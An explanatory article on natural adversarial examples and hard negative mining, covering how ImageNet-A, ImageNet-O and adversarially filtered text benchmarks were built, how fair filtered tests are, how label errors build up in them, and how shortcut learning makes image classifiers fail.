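# Natural adversarial examples and hard negative mining: how models fail without an attacker

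## What natural adversarial examples and hard negatives are

A natural adversarial example is an ordinary, unaltered input, such as a photograph or a sentence, that people classify or answer correctly but a machine-learning model gets wrong. A hard negative is an input that does not contain a model's target, such as a face, but that the model scores as if it did, or almost as high. Researchers collect natural adversarial examples mainly to test models, and hard negatives mainly to train them. They find both in much the same way, by running an existing model over a large amount of material and keeping what it gets wrong.

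*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 photographs that image-recognition models misclassify. In one series of pictures of an American alligator swimming, a model's prediction changes between unrelated categories from one frame to the next. The model labels other pictures of the animal as cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. No one retouched the pictures, and a person sees an alligator in all of them.

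### Classifiers, detectors and their errors

The model here is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers discussed here learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories. The classifier computes a score for each category. The scores sum to one, and the highest score is the classifier's confidence. Ideally, about 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence would be right, but confidence often does not match accuracy in this way. One ImageNet-A photograph shows a candle, and ResNet-50, a common image classifier of the time, labels it a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin and no carved face.

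A classifier learns from a training set of labelled examples, and developers then measure it on a test set of new ones. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explains that machine learning has traditionally drawn both sets independently from the same distribution. For photographs, this means that both sets come from roughly the same source, and each kind of picture is as likely to appear in one set as in the other. He notes that models tested this way began to reach human-level scores on several benchmarks around 2013. He has reservations about the comparison with humans because people are not very good at some of the obscure ImageNet categories, such as the dhole, an Asian wild dog. Benchmark pictures also tend to be clean, canonical views, whereas people with phones take odd ones.

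A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given, and ImageNet-A is a severe example. In the first version of the paper, ResNeXt-50, a classifier that was not used to select the photographs, correctly classified 89.22% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures in the 200 categories that ImageNet-A covers, but only 1.31% of the pictures in ImageNet-A.

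A detector answers a narrower question: is the target present and, sometimes, where? A face detector may work through an image window by window, giving each small square a score. A window that contains a face is a positive and any other window is a negative. When the detector accepts a negative, that is a false positive, or false alarm; when it misses a positive, that is a false negative. (If somebody has filed a training example among the negatives although it does contain the target, the error lies in the data and not in the detector. Such an example is a mislabelled negative.)

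Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the real targets it finds. If TP is the number of targets found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of targets missed, precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN).

Sung's 1996 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection*, reports counts that show how the two can diverge. Sung ran two face detectors on 23 cluttered images containing 147 frontal faces. Both were trained on the same 4,150 face patterns and on about 40,000 non-face patterns. He chose the non-faces for one detector at random. For the other, about 6,000 of the non-faces were patterns that an earlier version of that detector had mistaken for faces. The percentages below are calculated from his counts.

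| Non-faces in training | Faces found | Faces missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 132 | 15 | 44 | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| Partly chosen from earlier mistakes | 124 | 23 | 13 | 84.4% | 90.5% |

The detector trained on the chosen non-faces makes fewer errors in total, 36 compared with 59, but it misses more faces. Whether it is better depends on how serious a missed face is compared with a false detection.

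False alarms matter a lot in detection because targets are rare. Wu, Rehg and Mullin, in *Learning a Rare Event Detection Cascade by Direct Feature Selection*, say that an image contains millions of face-sized windows, of which typically only a few contain a face. Suppose a detector examines one million windows, finds all five faces and wrongly accepts one window in ten thousand. It produces about 100 false alarms, so its precision is below 5%.

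### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The phrase "adversarial example" is older than ImageNet-A and first referred to images with small, computed changes. Goodfellow coined it while helping with a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and others. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) still defines it as an input that someone has "modified very slightly" to make a classifier err. In a familiar example from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an attacker adds an engineered perturbation, a small calculated pattern, to a picture of a panda, and the classifier then labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

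The OpenAI article, by Goodfellow and five co-authors, counts any input as an adversarial example if an attacker created it on purpose to make a model err. This definition requires intent but doesn't require the attacker to modify an existing input.

A year later Goodfellow acknowledged that the field had no standard definition and clarified his own. Under his definition, the input need not be a slightly changed copy of a clean one. He judges the model against correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. An input designed to mislead a model is an adversarial example even if the model gets it right, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

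Goodfellow's test case is a photograph he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model gave it a single tag, "material". His family could tell it was fruit, but apple was only their best guess. Goodfellow did not alter the photograph, but he counts it as adversarial because he deliberately looked for a strange context that would make the model fail. Earlier in the same lecture, he used the picture as an example of the unusual photographs that ordinary phone users take. By his definition, an identical picture would not be adversarial if someone had taken it only to record their shopping.

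Hendrycks and colleagues define natural adversarial examples as real-world, unmodified and naturally occurring examples that sharply lower a classifier's accuracy. Unlike Goodfellow's definition, theirs does not require that anyone intended to cause a mistake, but it does require the model to make one. A photograph that every model labels correctly is therefore not a natural adversarial example for any of them.

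### Who the adversary is

ImageNet-A is adversarial because of how its images were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures in bulk from iNaturalist and other websites, then removed those that their ResNet-50 classifiers recognised, so only pictures the classifiers got wrong could remain. The people who uploaded the wildlife photographs to iNaturalist were not attacking a classifier.

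One can object that the word "adversarial" is misleading here. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* before ImageNet-A appeared, but their definition supports the objection. They hold that an input is an adversarial example because an adversary supplied it, not because the input itself is special, and that the phrase "requires a clear concept of an adversary". A photograph of a swimming alligator has no obvious adversary. "Adversarial" also suggests security, so a reader may conclude that a system without enemies has nothing to worry about, even though it could encounter such photographs in ordinary use.

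Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the same paper in their reply. Gilmer and colleagues complain there that most research on defences allows the attacker only restricted changes to a given input, while real attackers often have far more freedom. Their scheme runs from changes that no human could detect to unconstrained input, where the attacker may submit anything that works. An attacker with that much freedom doesn't need to compute a perturbation, and can search existing photographs and submit one that the classifier already gets wrong. Making ImageNet-A amounted to carrying out that search, with the researchers acting as the attacker, and this is the sense in which Hendrycks and colleagues write that images may be "constructed or chosen adversarially".

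This seems right for the ResNet-50 classifiers used to do the filtering, but less so for later models. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a procedure that does not depend on the defender's model only defines a distribution of inputs, and that a defender can train on samples from it. For a classifier built years later, ImageNet-A is a fixed set of difficult photographs that nobody has searched for that classifier's particular weaknesses. "Adversarial" therefore describes how the set was made rather than a permanent property of the pictures. The later version of the paper leans toward this reading, keeping the title but referring mostly to "adversarially filtered" images. Adversarial filtration means building a test set by keeping only the inputs that a chosen model, called the filter model, gets wrong.

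### Hard and easy negatives

A model's mistakes can also be used to sort training data. Suppose a face detector scores each window between 0 and 1 and reports a face when the score is above 0.5, as Sung's did. A window on a blank wall might score 0.01. This is an easy negative, because the detector already rejects it with confidence and training on a thousand more walls would change very little. A patch of foliage with two dark gaps above a bright leaf, like eyes above a nose, might score 0.8. That patch is a hard negative, and so is a similar one that scores 0.45, which the detector only just rejects. A person sees leaves in both. Sung's real cases were just as ordinary. When trained with randomly drawn non-faces, his detector reported a face near the left knee of the footballer Mia Hamm.

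Negatives are easy to find. Valmadre, Sridharan and Lucey (2014), in *Learning Detectors Quickly Using Structured Covariance Matrices*, note that every sub-window of an image without the object can be used as a valid negative. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples*, observe that background regions can outnumber object regions by 100 to 1, and that most negatives are easy for the detector while only a few are difficult. A random sample will therefore contain few difficult negatives. Hard negative mining uses the current detector to find them, then trains on them.

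Whether a negative is hard depends on the detector and its stage of training. After another round of training, the foliage may score 0.1, and some other pattern may have become a hard negative. Natural adversarial examples are also defined relative to a particular model.

The two categories overlap but are not the same. The alligator picture that the classifier labeled "lynx" would be a hard negative for a lynx detector that gave it a high score, because it contains no lynx. For an alligator detector that failed to recognize it, the same picture would be a missed positive, which a search for hard negatives does not find. A hard negative also doesn't have to be easy for people. A large grey dog at dusk may be a hard negative for a wolf detector and also be hard for a park ranger to identify.

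### The common origin in Sung's work

Both practices trace back to Sung's thesis, submitted in December 1995 and issued by MIT as a report the following month. The later version of the ImageNet-A paper credits the thesis with adversarial filtration. Wan and colleagues credit Sung and his supervisor, Tomaso Poggio, with introducing hard negative mining, though their reference combines the thesis's title with the number of an earlier memo. That memo, *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (Sung and Poggio, 1994), presented a face detector that models both faces and non-faces by a few typical patterns.

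Sung had so few face pictures that he added mirror images and slightly rotated copies. Non-faces were limitless, since any square of any image that doesn't frame a face is one, but he had limited disk space and computing time. To decide which non-faces to keep, he turned to active learning, the study of learners that choose their own examples. His ideal rule was to choose the example that would most reduce the expected gap between the learner's estimated function and the true one. That rule takes too much computation for many kinds of model, so he instead sampled where the current estimate was most uncertain.

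Sung actually used an even cruder "boot-strap" strategy, which runs the detector on pictures without faces and adds whatever it mistakes for a face to the training set. Labeling these examples takes little work because the right answer for every window in such a picture is "no face". The strategy assumes that the detector's estimate is most uncertain for the patterns it gets wrong, which Sung grants may not always hold. In *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1996) adopted the same strategy, which spared them from picking non-face examples by hand.

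Sung added his detector's mistakes to the next training set so that the next detector would not repeat them. Hendrycks and colleagues instead put the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong into ImageNet-A, a test set for other models. Sung also described a more general version of his strategy, which collects misclassified positives as well as negatives. That version is closer to ImageNet-A than the negatives-only mining that became standard in object detection, because every photograph in ImageNet-A shows the object that the classifier failed to recognise.

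## How natural adversarial examples are collected

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs that members of the public had already labelled. Users of iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, have identified the animals in millions of pictures, and users of the photo-sharing site Flickr have tagged even more pictures of objects. The researchers downloaded images from both sites and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. They needed these sources because filtering ImageNet's own test pictures would have left some categories empty.

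"Natural Adversarial Examples" uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, chosen so that confusing one with another would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, is worse than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. The selection leaves out rare categories, objects that have changed a lot since 2012 (the iPod), things that are usually in the background (valleys) and categories that overlap ("bee" and "bee house").

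### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 classifiers, both trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained one further on the 200 categories alone and ignored the other's scores for the remaining 800. Each classifier processed ten crops of every picture. The researchers deleted a picture if either classifier got any crop right or gave the true category more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist, 8,925 (11%) remained.

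Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others. To get a variety of errors, the researchers kept at most 15 pictures of each confusion. This reduced the number of dragonfly pictures to 1,452, enough for about 97 different wrong labels at 15 pictures each.

Graduate students then went through the shortlist by hand, which took several months for the whole dataset. They had memorised the categories so they would notice when a picture contained two, and they kept only clear pictures that showed one. They picked 80 dragonfly pictures, about one in a thousand of those downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have picked hundreds more given more time, so the number depends on how long the students spent and how strict they were, as well as on how rare such pictures are.

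Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students correctly classify about 90% of the 7,500 pictures in the final set. A person who had not studied the list of categories might do worse. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from the classifier used for filtering, gets about 2% right, while classifiers usually get 90% or more right on ordinary pictures of the same categories.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how much ImageNet-A as a whole differs from ImageNet. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of pictures. Identical sets have a distance of zero. ImageNet's own validation and test pictures are about 0.99 apart, and each set is about 50 from ImageNet-A. Some of that gap presumably comes from the websites rather than the filter, since snapshots of wildlife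 look different from ImageNet's tidy close-ups. But the change of source can't explain the low scores by itself. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly snapshots because at least one classifier recognised the insect in some crop or came fairly close.

### ImageNet-O

The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, a companion set of 2,000 pictures that exposes a different failure. Each picture shows something outside all of a classifier's categories. The classifier still has to pick a category, and it does so with high confidence when its confidence should be low.

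The researchers started from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection, and removed every image that belongs to the standard 1,000 categories. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those categories with high confidence, and again selected clear ones by hand. One image shows verdigris, the green film on old copper. Others show a T. rex, which looks much like a triceratops, one of the 1,000 categories. Earlier tests of this kind used textures, scenery or synthetic blobs, which differ from ImageNet photographs in so many ways that simple image statistics can be enough to detect some of them.

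This test uses the classifier to detect anomalies. The anomaly score is the negative of the classifier's confidence, so a picture classified with 97% confidence scores −0.97 and one classified with 30% confidence scores −0.30, which counts as more anomalous. The researchers pool the 2,000 anomalies with ordinary ImageNet pictures and rank everything by this score. They then calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarizes the detector's precision and recall across all alarm thresholds. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and a random ranking gives the share of anomalies in the pool, which is 2,000 out of 12,000, or 16.67%. DenseNet-121 gets 16.11% and a newly trained ResNet-50 gets 16.20%, so ranking these pictures by either model's confidence is no better than ranking them at random.

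Steven Basart, who co-wrote the paper, treats "hard-negative examples" and "natural adversarial examples" as synonyms in his thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). "Hard-negative examples" fits ImageNet-O better than ImageNet-A, because ImageNet-O's pictures contain none of the 1,000 target classes.

### What a score on a filtered test set means

A score of 2% on ImageNet-A does not mean that DenseNet-121 gets 98% of photographs wrong. Suppose that a filter model, A, errs on 110 of 1,000 pictures, or 11%. Those 110 pictures become the test set, and A scores 0% on it by construction. Now take another model, B, which also errs on 110 of the original 1,000. B's score on the filtered set depends entirely on which pictures those are:

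- If B's errors are independent of A's, B gets 11% of the filtered pictures wrong, about 12 of them, and scores 89%.
- If B errs on exactly the same pictures as A, it scores 0%.
- If half of B's errors coincide with A's, it scores 50%.

B is right about 89% of the original pictures in every case. In general, B's score is 1 − P(A and B both wrong) / P(A wrong), which is the fraction of A's errors that B avoids. Converting this score into B's error rate on the original pictures requires knowing how B does on the pictures the filter removed.

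The 11% is taken from the dragonfly images, where it only roughly approximates an error rate. The ImageNet-A filter required failure on every crop, which biases the figure low. Some of the 8,925 images that passed the filter were also bad pictures or had wrong tags, which biases it high.

The result on ImageNet-A is close to the 0% case. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17%. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%, and VGG-19, an older design, scored 2.11%. If the original errors had been accidents of one training run, the new ResNet-50 would have classified most of these pictures correctly. Researchers call it transfer when an input causes errors in models that played no part in choosing it. The filter's strictness probably helped, since an error that persists across ten crops and two classifiers is likely to persist in a third.

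Examples selected because they fool one model might not have fooled others. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that in earlier work on text, items that the language model BERT got wrong did not reliably cause errors in GPT-1, a weaker model.

### Filtration in text

Language researchers had used adversarial filtration earlier, mainly to remove giveaways. When people write the wrong answers for a multiple-choice test, they leave patterns in length and word choice, and a model can learn to spot a wrong answer without understanding the question. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to remove such patterns from 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one question, a woman on stage sits down at a piano, and in the right ending she sets her fingers on the keys.

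The right ending is the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 wrong ones for each question. The researchers split the questions at random into two parts. They trained a group of simple classifiers on one part, using stylistic features such as length and common words. In the other part, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily rejected with others that the classifiers rated more likely to be right. They repeated this with new splits until the classifiers' accuracy had dropped from about 60% to nearly chance. Finally, crowd workers removed gibberish and endings that were better than the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

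The procedure used to build SWAG searches for hard negatives, but its aim is to create a test rather than a better detector. Because the wrong endings are machine-generated, SWAG questions are not natural adversarial examples in the strict sense.

BERT soon reached 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that it had done so largely by learning to recognise machine-written text. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings without the context, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, its accuracy was still 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

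HellaSwag, a new set of 70,000 questions, used a better text generator and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the filter model. People scored 95.6% on the final set and BERT-Large 47.3%. At first, people got only 60% right on the part that came from video captions, because some of the endings the filter had selected were realistic continuations, in other words mislabelled negatives. The researchers had workers rate the endings and replaced the realistic ones over several rounds, after which people's accuracy on that part rose to 94%.

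AFLite, an algorithm first proposed in *WinoGrande* (2019), filters an existing dataset and needs no generated answers. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe how it works:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists, and let each one predict the labels of the items left out of its subset.
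3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided they exceed a set threshold, and repeat from step 2 until too few items exceed it.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT, fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. RoBERTa reached 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size as the filtered set, so the smaller training set was not the main reason for the drop. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

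RoBERTa's accuracy remains far above zero because AFLite is a milder filter than the one used to build ImageNet-A. AFLite removes only the easiest items, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest.

### Tests that people write against a model

Researchers can also ask people to write new items that a model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid writers a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect". The writer had to produce a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked every successful statement, which counted only if at least two people confirmed the label.

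One passage explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are used for hand-to-hand combat. The writer wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model classified this statement as following from the passage. Even here, one of the three checkers disagreed with the writer's label.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, the first against BERT and the other two against groups of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the items from earlier rounds. Their results are a real example of the shared-error arithmetic. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa after both had trained on two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

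| Model | MNLI (ordinary test) | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores about four points higher than BERT on the ordinary test. It leads by almost 48 points on the items written against BERT and falls behind on the items written against RoBERTa. Guessing would give 33%, so the results in the last two columns are all poor, but ranking the two models by those columns would give the wrong order.

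*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform, where people try to write items that a target model gets wrong and another person gets right. These items are adversarial in Goodfellow's sense, because people write them to cause mistakes. They are natural only in the loose sense that a person wrote them in ordinary language.

### Is a filtered test fair?

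Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a model can beat the filter model on such a test by making fewer errors or just by making different ones. Model B in the example above scores 89% against A's 0% without being any better. They worry that this gives developers a reason to avoid the data the filter model learned from, so that a new model doesn't share the old one's quirks, and then claim progress.

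They also complain that the test leaves out whatever the filter model already does well, so a new model could lose one of those abilities without scoring lower.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the fairness concern in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They applied a version of AFLite to the test items of four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Stronger filter models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filtering. But the ranking of the models changed with the filter. A model usually dropped several places, and never rose, on a test filtered with its own pretrained version.

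Some of the reshuffling would be expected on any very hard test. After the strongest filtering, all 18 models score between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a handful of items can change the order, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. On the other two datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to score higher. The penalty for the filter model is harder to explain this way. HellaSwag does not rule out such a penalty, even though its filter model, BERT-Large, did better there than any other model tested. Most of the other models were a good deal weaker, so BERT-Large could have lost points and still come first.

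There is little sign that ImageNet-A is especially hard for ResNet-50, since DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 do no better than a newly trained ResNet-50. This doesn't refute Bowman and Dahl's argument, because a future classifier could still gain a lot by making different errors. A gain on ImageNet-A is therefore more convincing if the classifier also improves on images selected without ResNet-50.

Defenders of filtration reply that the discarded items were often easy because they contained shortcut features, which predict the label without making it true, as a green pasture predicts a cow. Le Bras and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and another on a filtered third of it, then tested both on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on word overlap between two sentences. The model trained on the filtered third did better on all three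 kinds of trick in HANS, scoring 46.3% compared with 28.2% on one of them. So the filter removes misleading items, but it can also remove good ones, and Le Bras and colleagues grant that some of the discarded items may have been genuinely easy.

Using more than one model is a partial remedy. In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues picked a model at random from a group for each attempt so that writers could not exploit the weakness of one network, although every model in the group was a RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied set of models and advise against measuring how hard a test is with the model that filtered it.

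Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary test sets and make them larger and more carefully labelled. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. But half a million items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million even on optimistic assumptions. Filtration is a cheap way to get a test that current models don't already pass, so it works well for finding failures, though it is a poor way to decide which of two similar models is better.

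### Wrong and multiple labels

A filter that keeps the photographs a model appears to get wrong also keeps mislabelled ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels and the filter model classifies all 10 correctly. Its predictions don't match the labels, so all 10 stay. If the model errs on 10% of the other 990, the filtered set contains 99 genuine errors and 10 bad labels, and the share of bad labels has risen from 1% to 9%. A more accurate filter model raises that share further, because it makes fewer genuine errors. If it errs on only 2% of the 990, bad labels make up about a third of the filtered set.

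Test sets built from model failures can contain many wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 pictures selected because models fail on them, and estimates that 36% of its labels are wrong, or 44% after a correction with a wide margin of error. About half of the pictures come from ImageNet, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that errors in ImageNet's labels pass directly into test sets derived from it.

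A label can also be correct but incomplete. If a picture shows a desk and a lamp but is labelled only "desk", a classifier that answers "lamp" is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the picture. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators relabelled the ImageNet pictures in 625 categories and found that roughly 40% had more than one valid label and about 5% had none. The annotators saw model suggestions as they worked, which may have influenced them.

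Text has the same problem, and the right label is often harder to determine. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and officials have argued for yes. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filter model, the less the original annotators had agreed on the items that remained. They could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Both papers discuss one remedy, which is to have models predict the distribution of annotators' answers, but this needs many more annotations per item.

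To guard against bad labels, Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs from outside ImageNet, so its labelling errors could not carry over directly, and the students rejected pictures that showed more than one category. The 90% estimate for human accuracy gives a rough idea of how many labels could still be wrong. If all the students' errors were really labelling faults, 10 out of 100 pictures would have bad labels. DenseNet-121 misses about 98 of the 100, so at least 88 of its mistakes would still be genuine. Bad labels therefore can't explain a score of 2%, although they could explain most of the remaining errors of a classifier that scored close to 90%.

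## Why image classifiers fail on unmodified photographs

Suppose a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs of each. In these photographs, 950 cows stand on grass and 50 on sand, while 950 camels stand on sand and 50 on grass. A rule based only on the background, with grass labeled "cow" and sand labeled "camel", gets 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs right, or 95%. It will also score about 95% on a test set from the same source.

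The rule fails on pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass. If this classifier served as a filter model, adversarial filtration would keep exactly those 100 pictures. Any other classifier that had learned the same rule would also get all of them wrong, whatever its design.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like this a shortcut. It works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails when the distribution shifts. If the ground in the pictures were unrelated to the animal, the grass-and-sand rule would be right half the time. Real classifiers make this kind of error. They misclassify cows on beaches, and one labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep".

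Geirhos and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which rats seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, they could no longer do it.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Sometimes a shortcut fits the training data as well as the intended rule does. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would say the task was to recognize shape, but at least two other rules also fit these pictures: position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

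More data of the same kind doesn't help, because in two million photographs of cows and camels with the same proportions, the ground would still predict the animal 95% of the time.

The cow and camel pictures include 100 counterexamples, so a good shape rule would beat the ground rule. Training may still settle for the ground rule, because that rule alone removes most of the loss. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each picture is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An untrained network gives each animal about 50%, so its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A network that has learned only the ground does best by giving 95% to the animal usually found on that ground. Its average loss is then −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.20, which is over 70% lower than the untrained network's.

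Learning the ground also weakens the training signal for other features. Each picture contributes a signal of strength 1 − *p* towards features that favour its correct label, where *p* is the probability the network gives that label. For a shape feature that gives the right answer on every picture, the signals add up to 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 at the start of training, but only 1,900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.95 = 190 once the network has learned the ground.

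Shape has a slight advantage at the start, because the 100 exceptions push against the ground feature and leave it with a push of 900. The network would still learn the ground first, probably because the ground is easier to learn. Almost any patch of the picture shows the ground's colour, whereas the outline of a cow changes with the viewing angle and the network has to assemble it from edges spread across the picture. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, speakers' tendency to shorten "airplane" to "plane". They also say that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. In the example, a push of 190 remains, so a network could still learn shape with enough training, or it could memorise the 100 exceptions.

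How easily a network learns a shortcut depends on its design as well as the data. The network in the star and moon experiment had a separate connection for every pixel, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, which according to Geirhos and colleagues would have prevented this shortcut. Most of the image classifiers discussed here are convolutional, but they can learn other shortcuts.

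### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case that Zech and colleagues found in 2018. A classifier detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good prediction.

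A made-up example shows how good such a prediction can look. Two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and pneumonia appears in 300 from the first and 10 from the second. A rule that scores every scan from the first hospital high and every scan from the second low finds 300 of the 310 cases. Given a random scan with pneumonia and a random scan without, it ranks the one with pneumonia higher about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital it does no better than chance, and the same would be true at a third hospital.

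The rule misses all ten patients with pneumonia at the second hospital. If a radiologist can see the disease on these patients' scans, the scans are natural adversarial examples for the rule. Unlike the grass behind a cow, this cue is one a doctor reading the scan would have no reason to consider. Some shortcut features are even subtler, such as fine patterns in photographs that people can barely see.

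### Texture and colour

A shortcut feature can also belong to the object itself. A classifier that recognises elephants by their grey, wrinkled skin will usually be right. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how much convolutional neural network (CNN) classifiers depend on texture. They used a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another to make 1,280 images, each with the shape of one category and the texture of a different one. One shows a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 labels an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. Its next two guesses are indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

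People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

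A substantial share of answers matched neither, because some of the repainted images were hard for people and classifiers alike.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. It chose the shape in 81% of the conflict images. They also tested a version of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the repainted set. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet using mostly texture, so training on it does little to make the network learn shape.

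It is harder to say how many natural failures this accounts for. Hendrycks and colleagues, who looked at tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A, think that classifiers may rely too heavily on colour and texture, and give pictures of dragonflies as an example. They also saw classifiers mistake thin radiating lines for harvestmen, the long-legged relatives of spiders. But shape and texture conflict completely in the repainted images, which rarely happens in a photograph. The experiment measures which cue classifiers follow when the two conflict, not how often they conflict.

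### Background

Many of the mistakes Hendrycks and colleagues describe involve an object's surroundings. Classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with the white-headed capuchin, a monkey. ImageNet gives each whole image a single label, so a classifier can learn to recognize an object partly by what often appears beside it.

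Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built test pictures with mixed foregrounds and backgrounds to study how much image classifiers rely on the background (*Noise or Signal*, 2020). They concluded that more accurate models rely on it less, according to Fatima, Jung and Keuper (*Corner Cases*, 2025).

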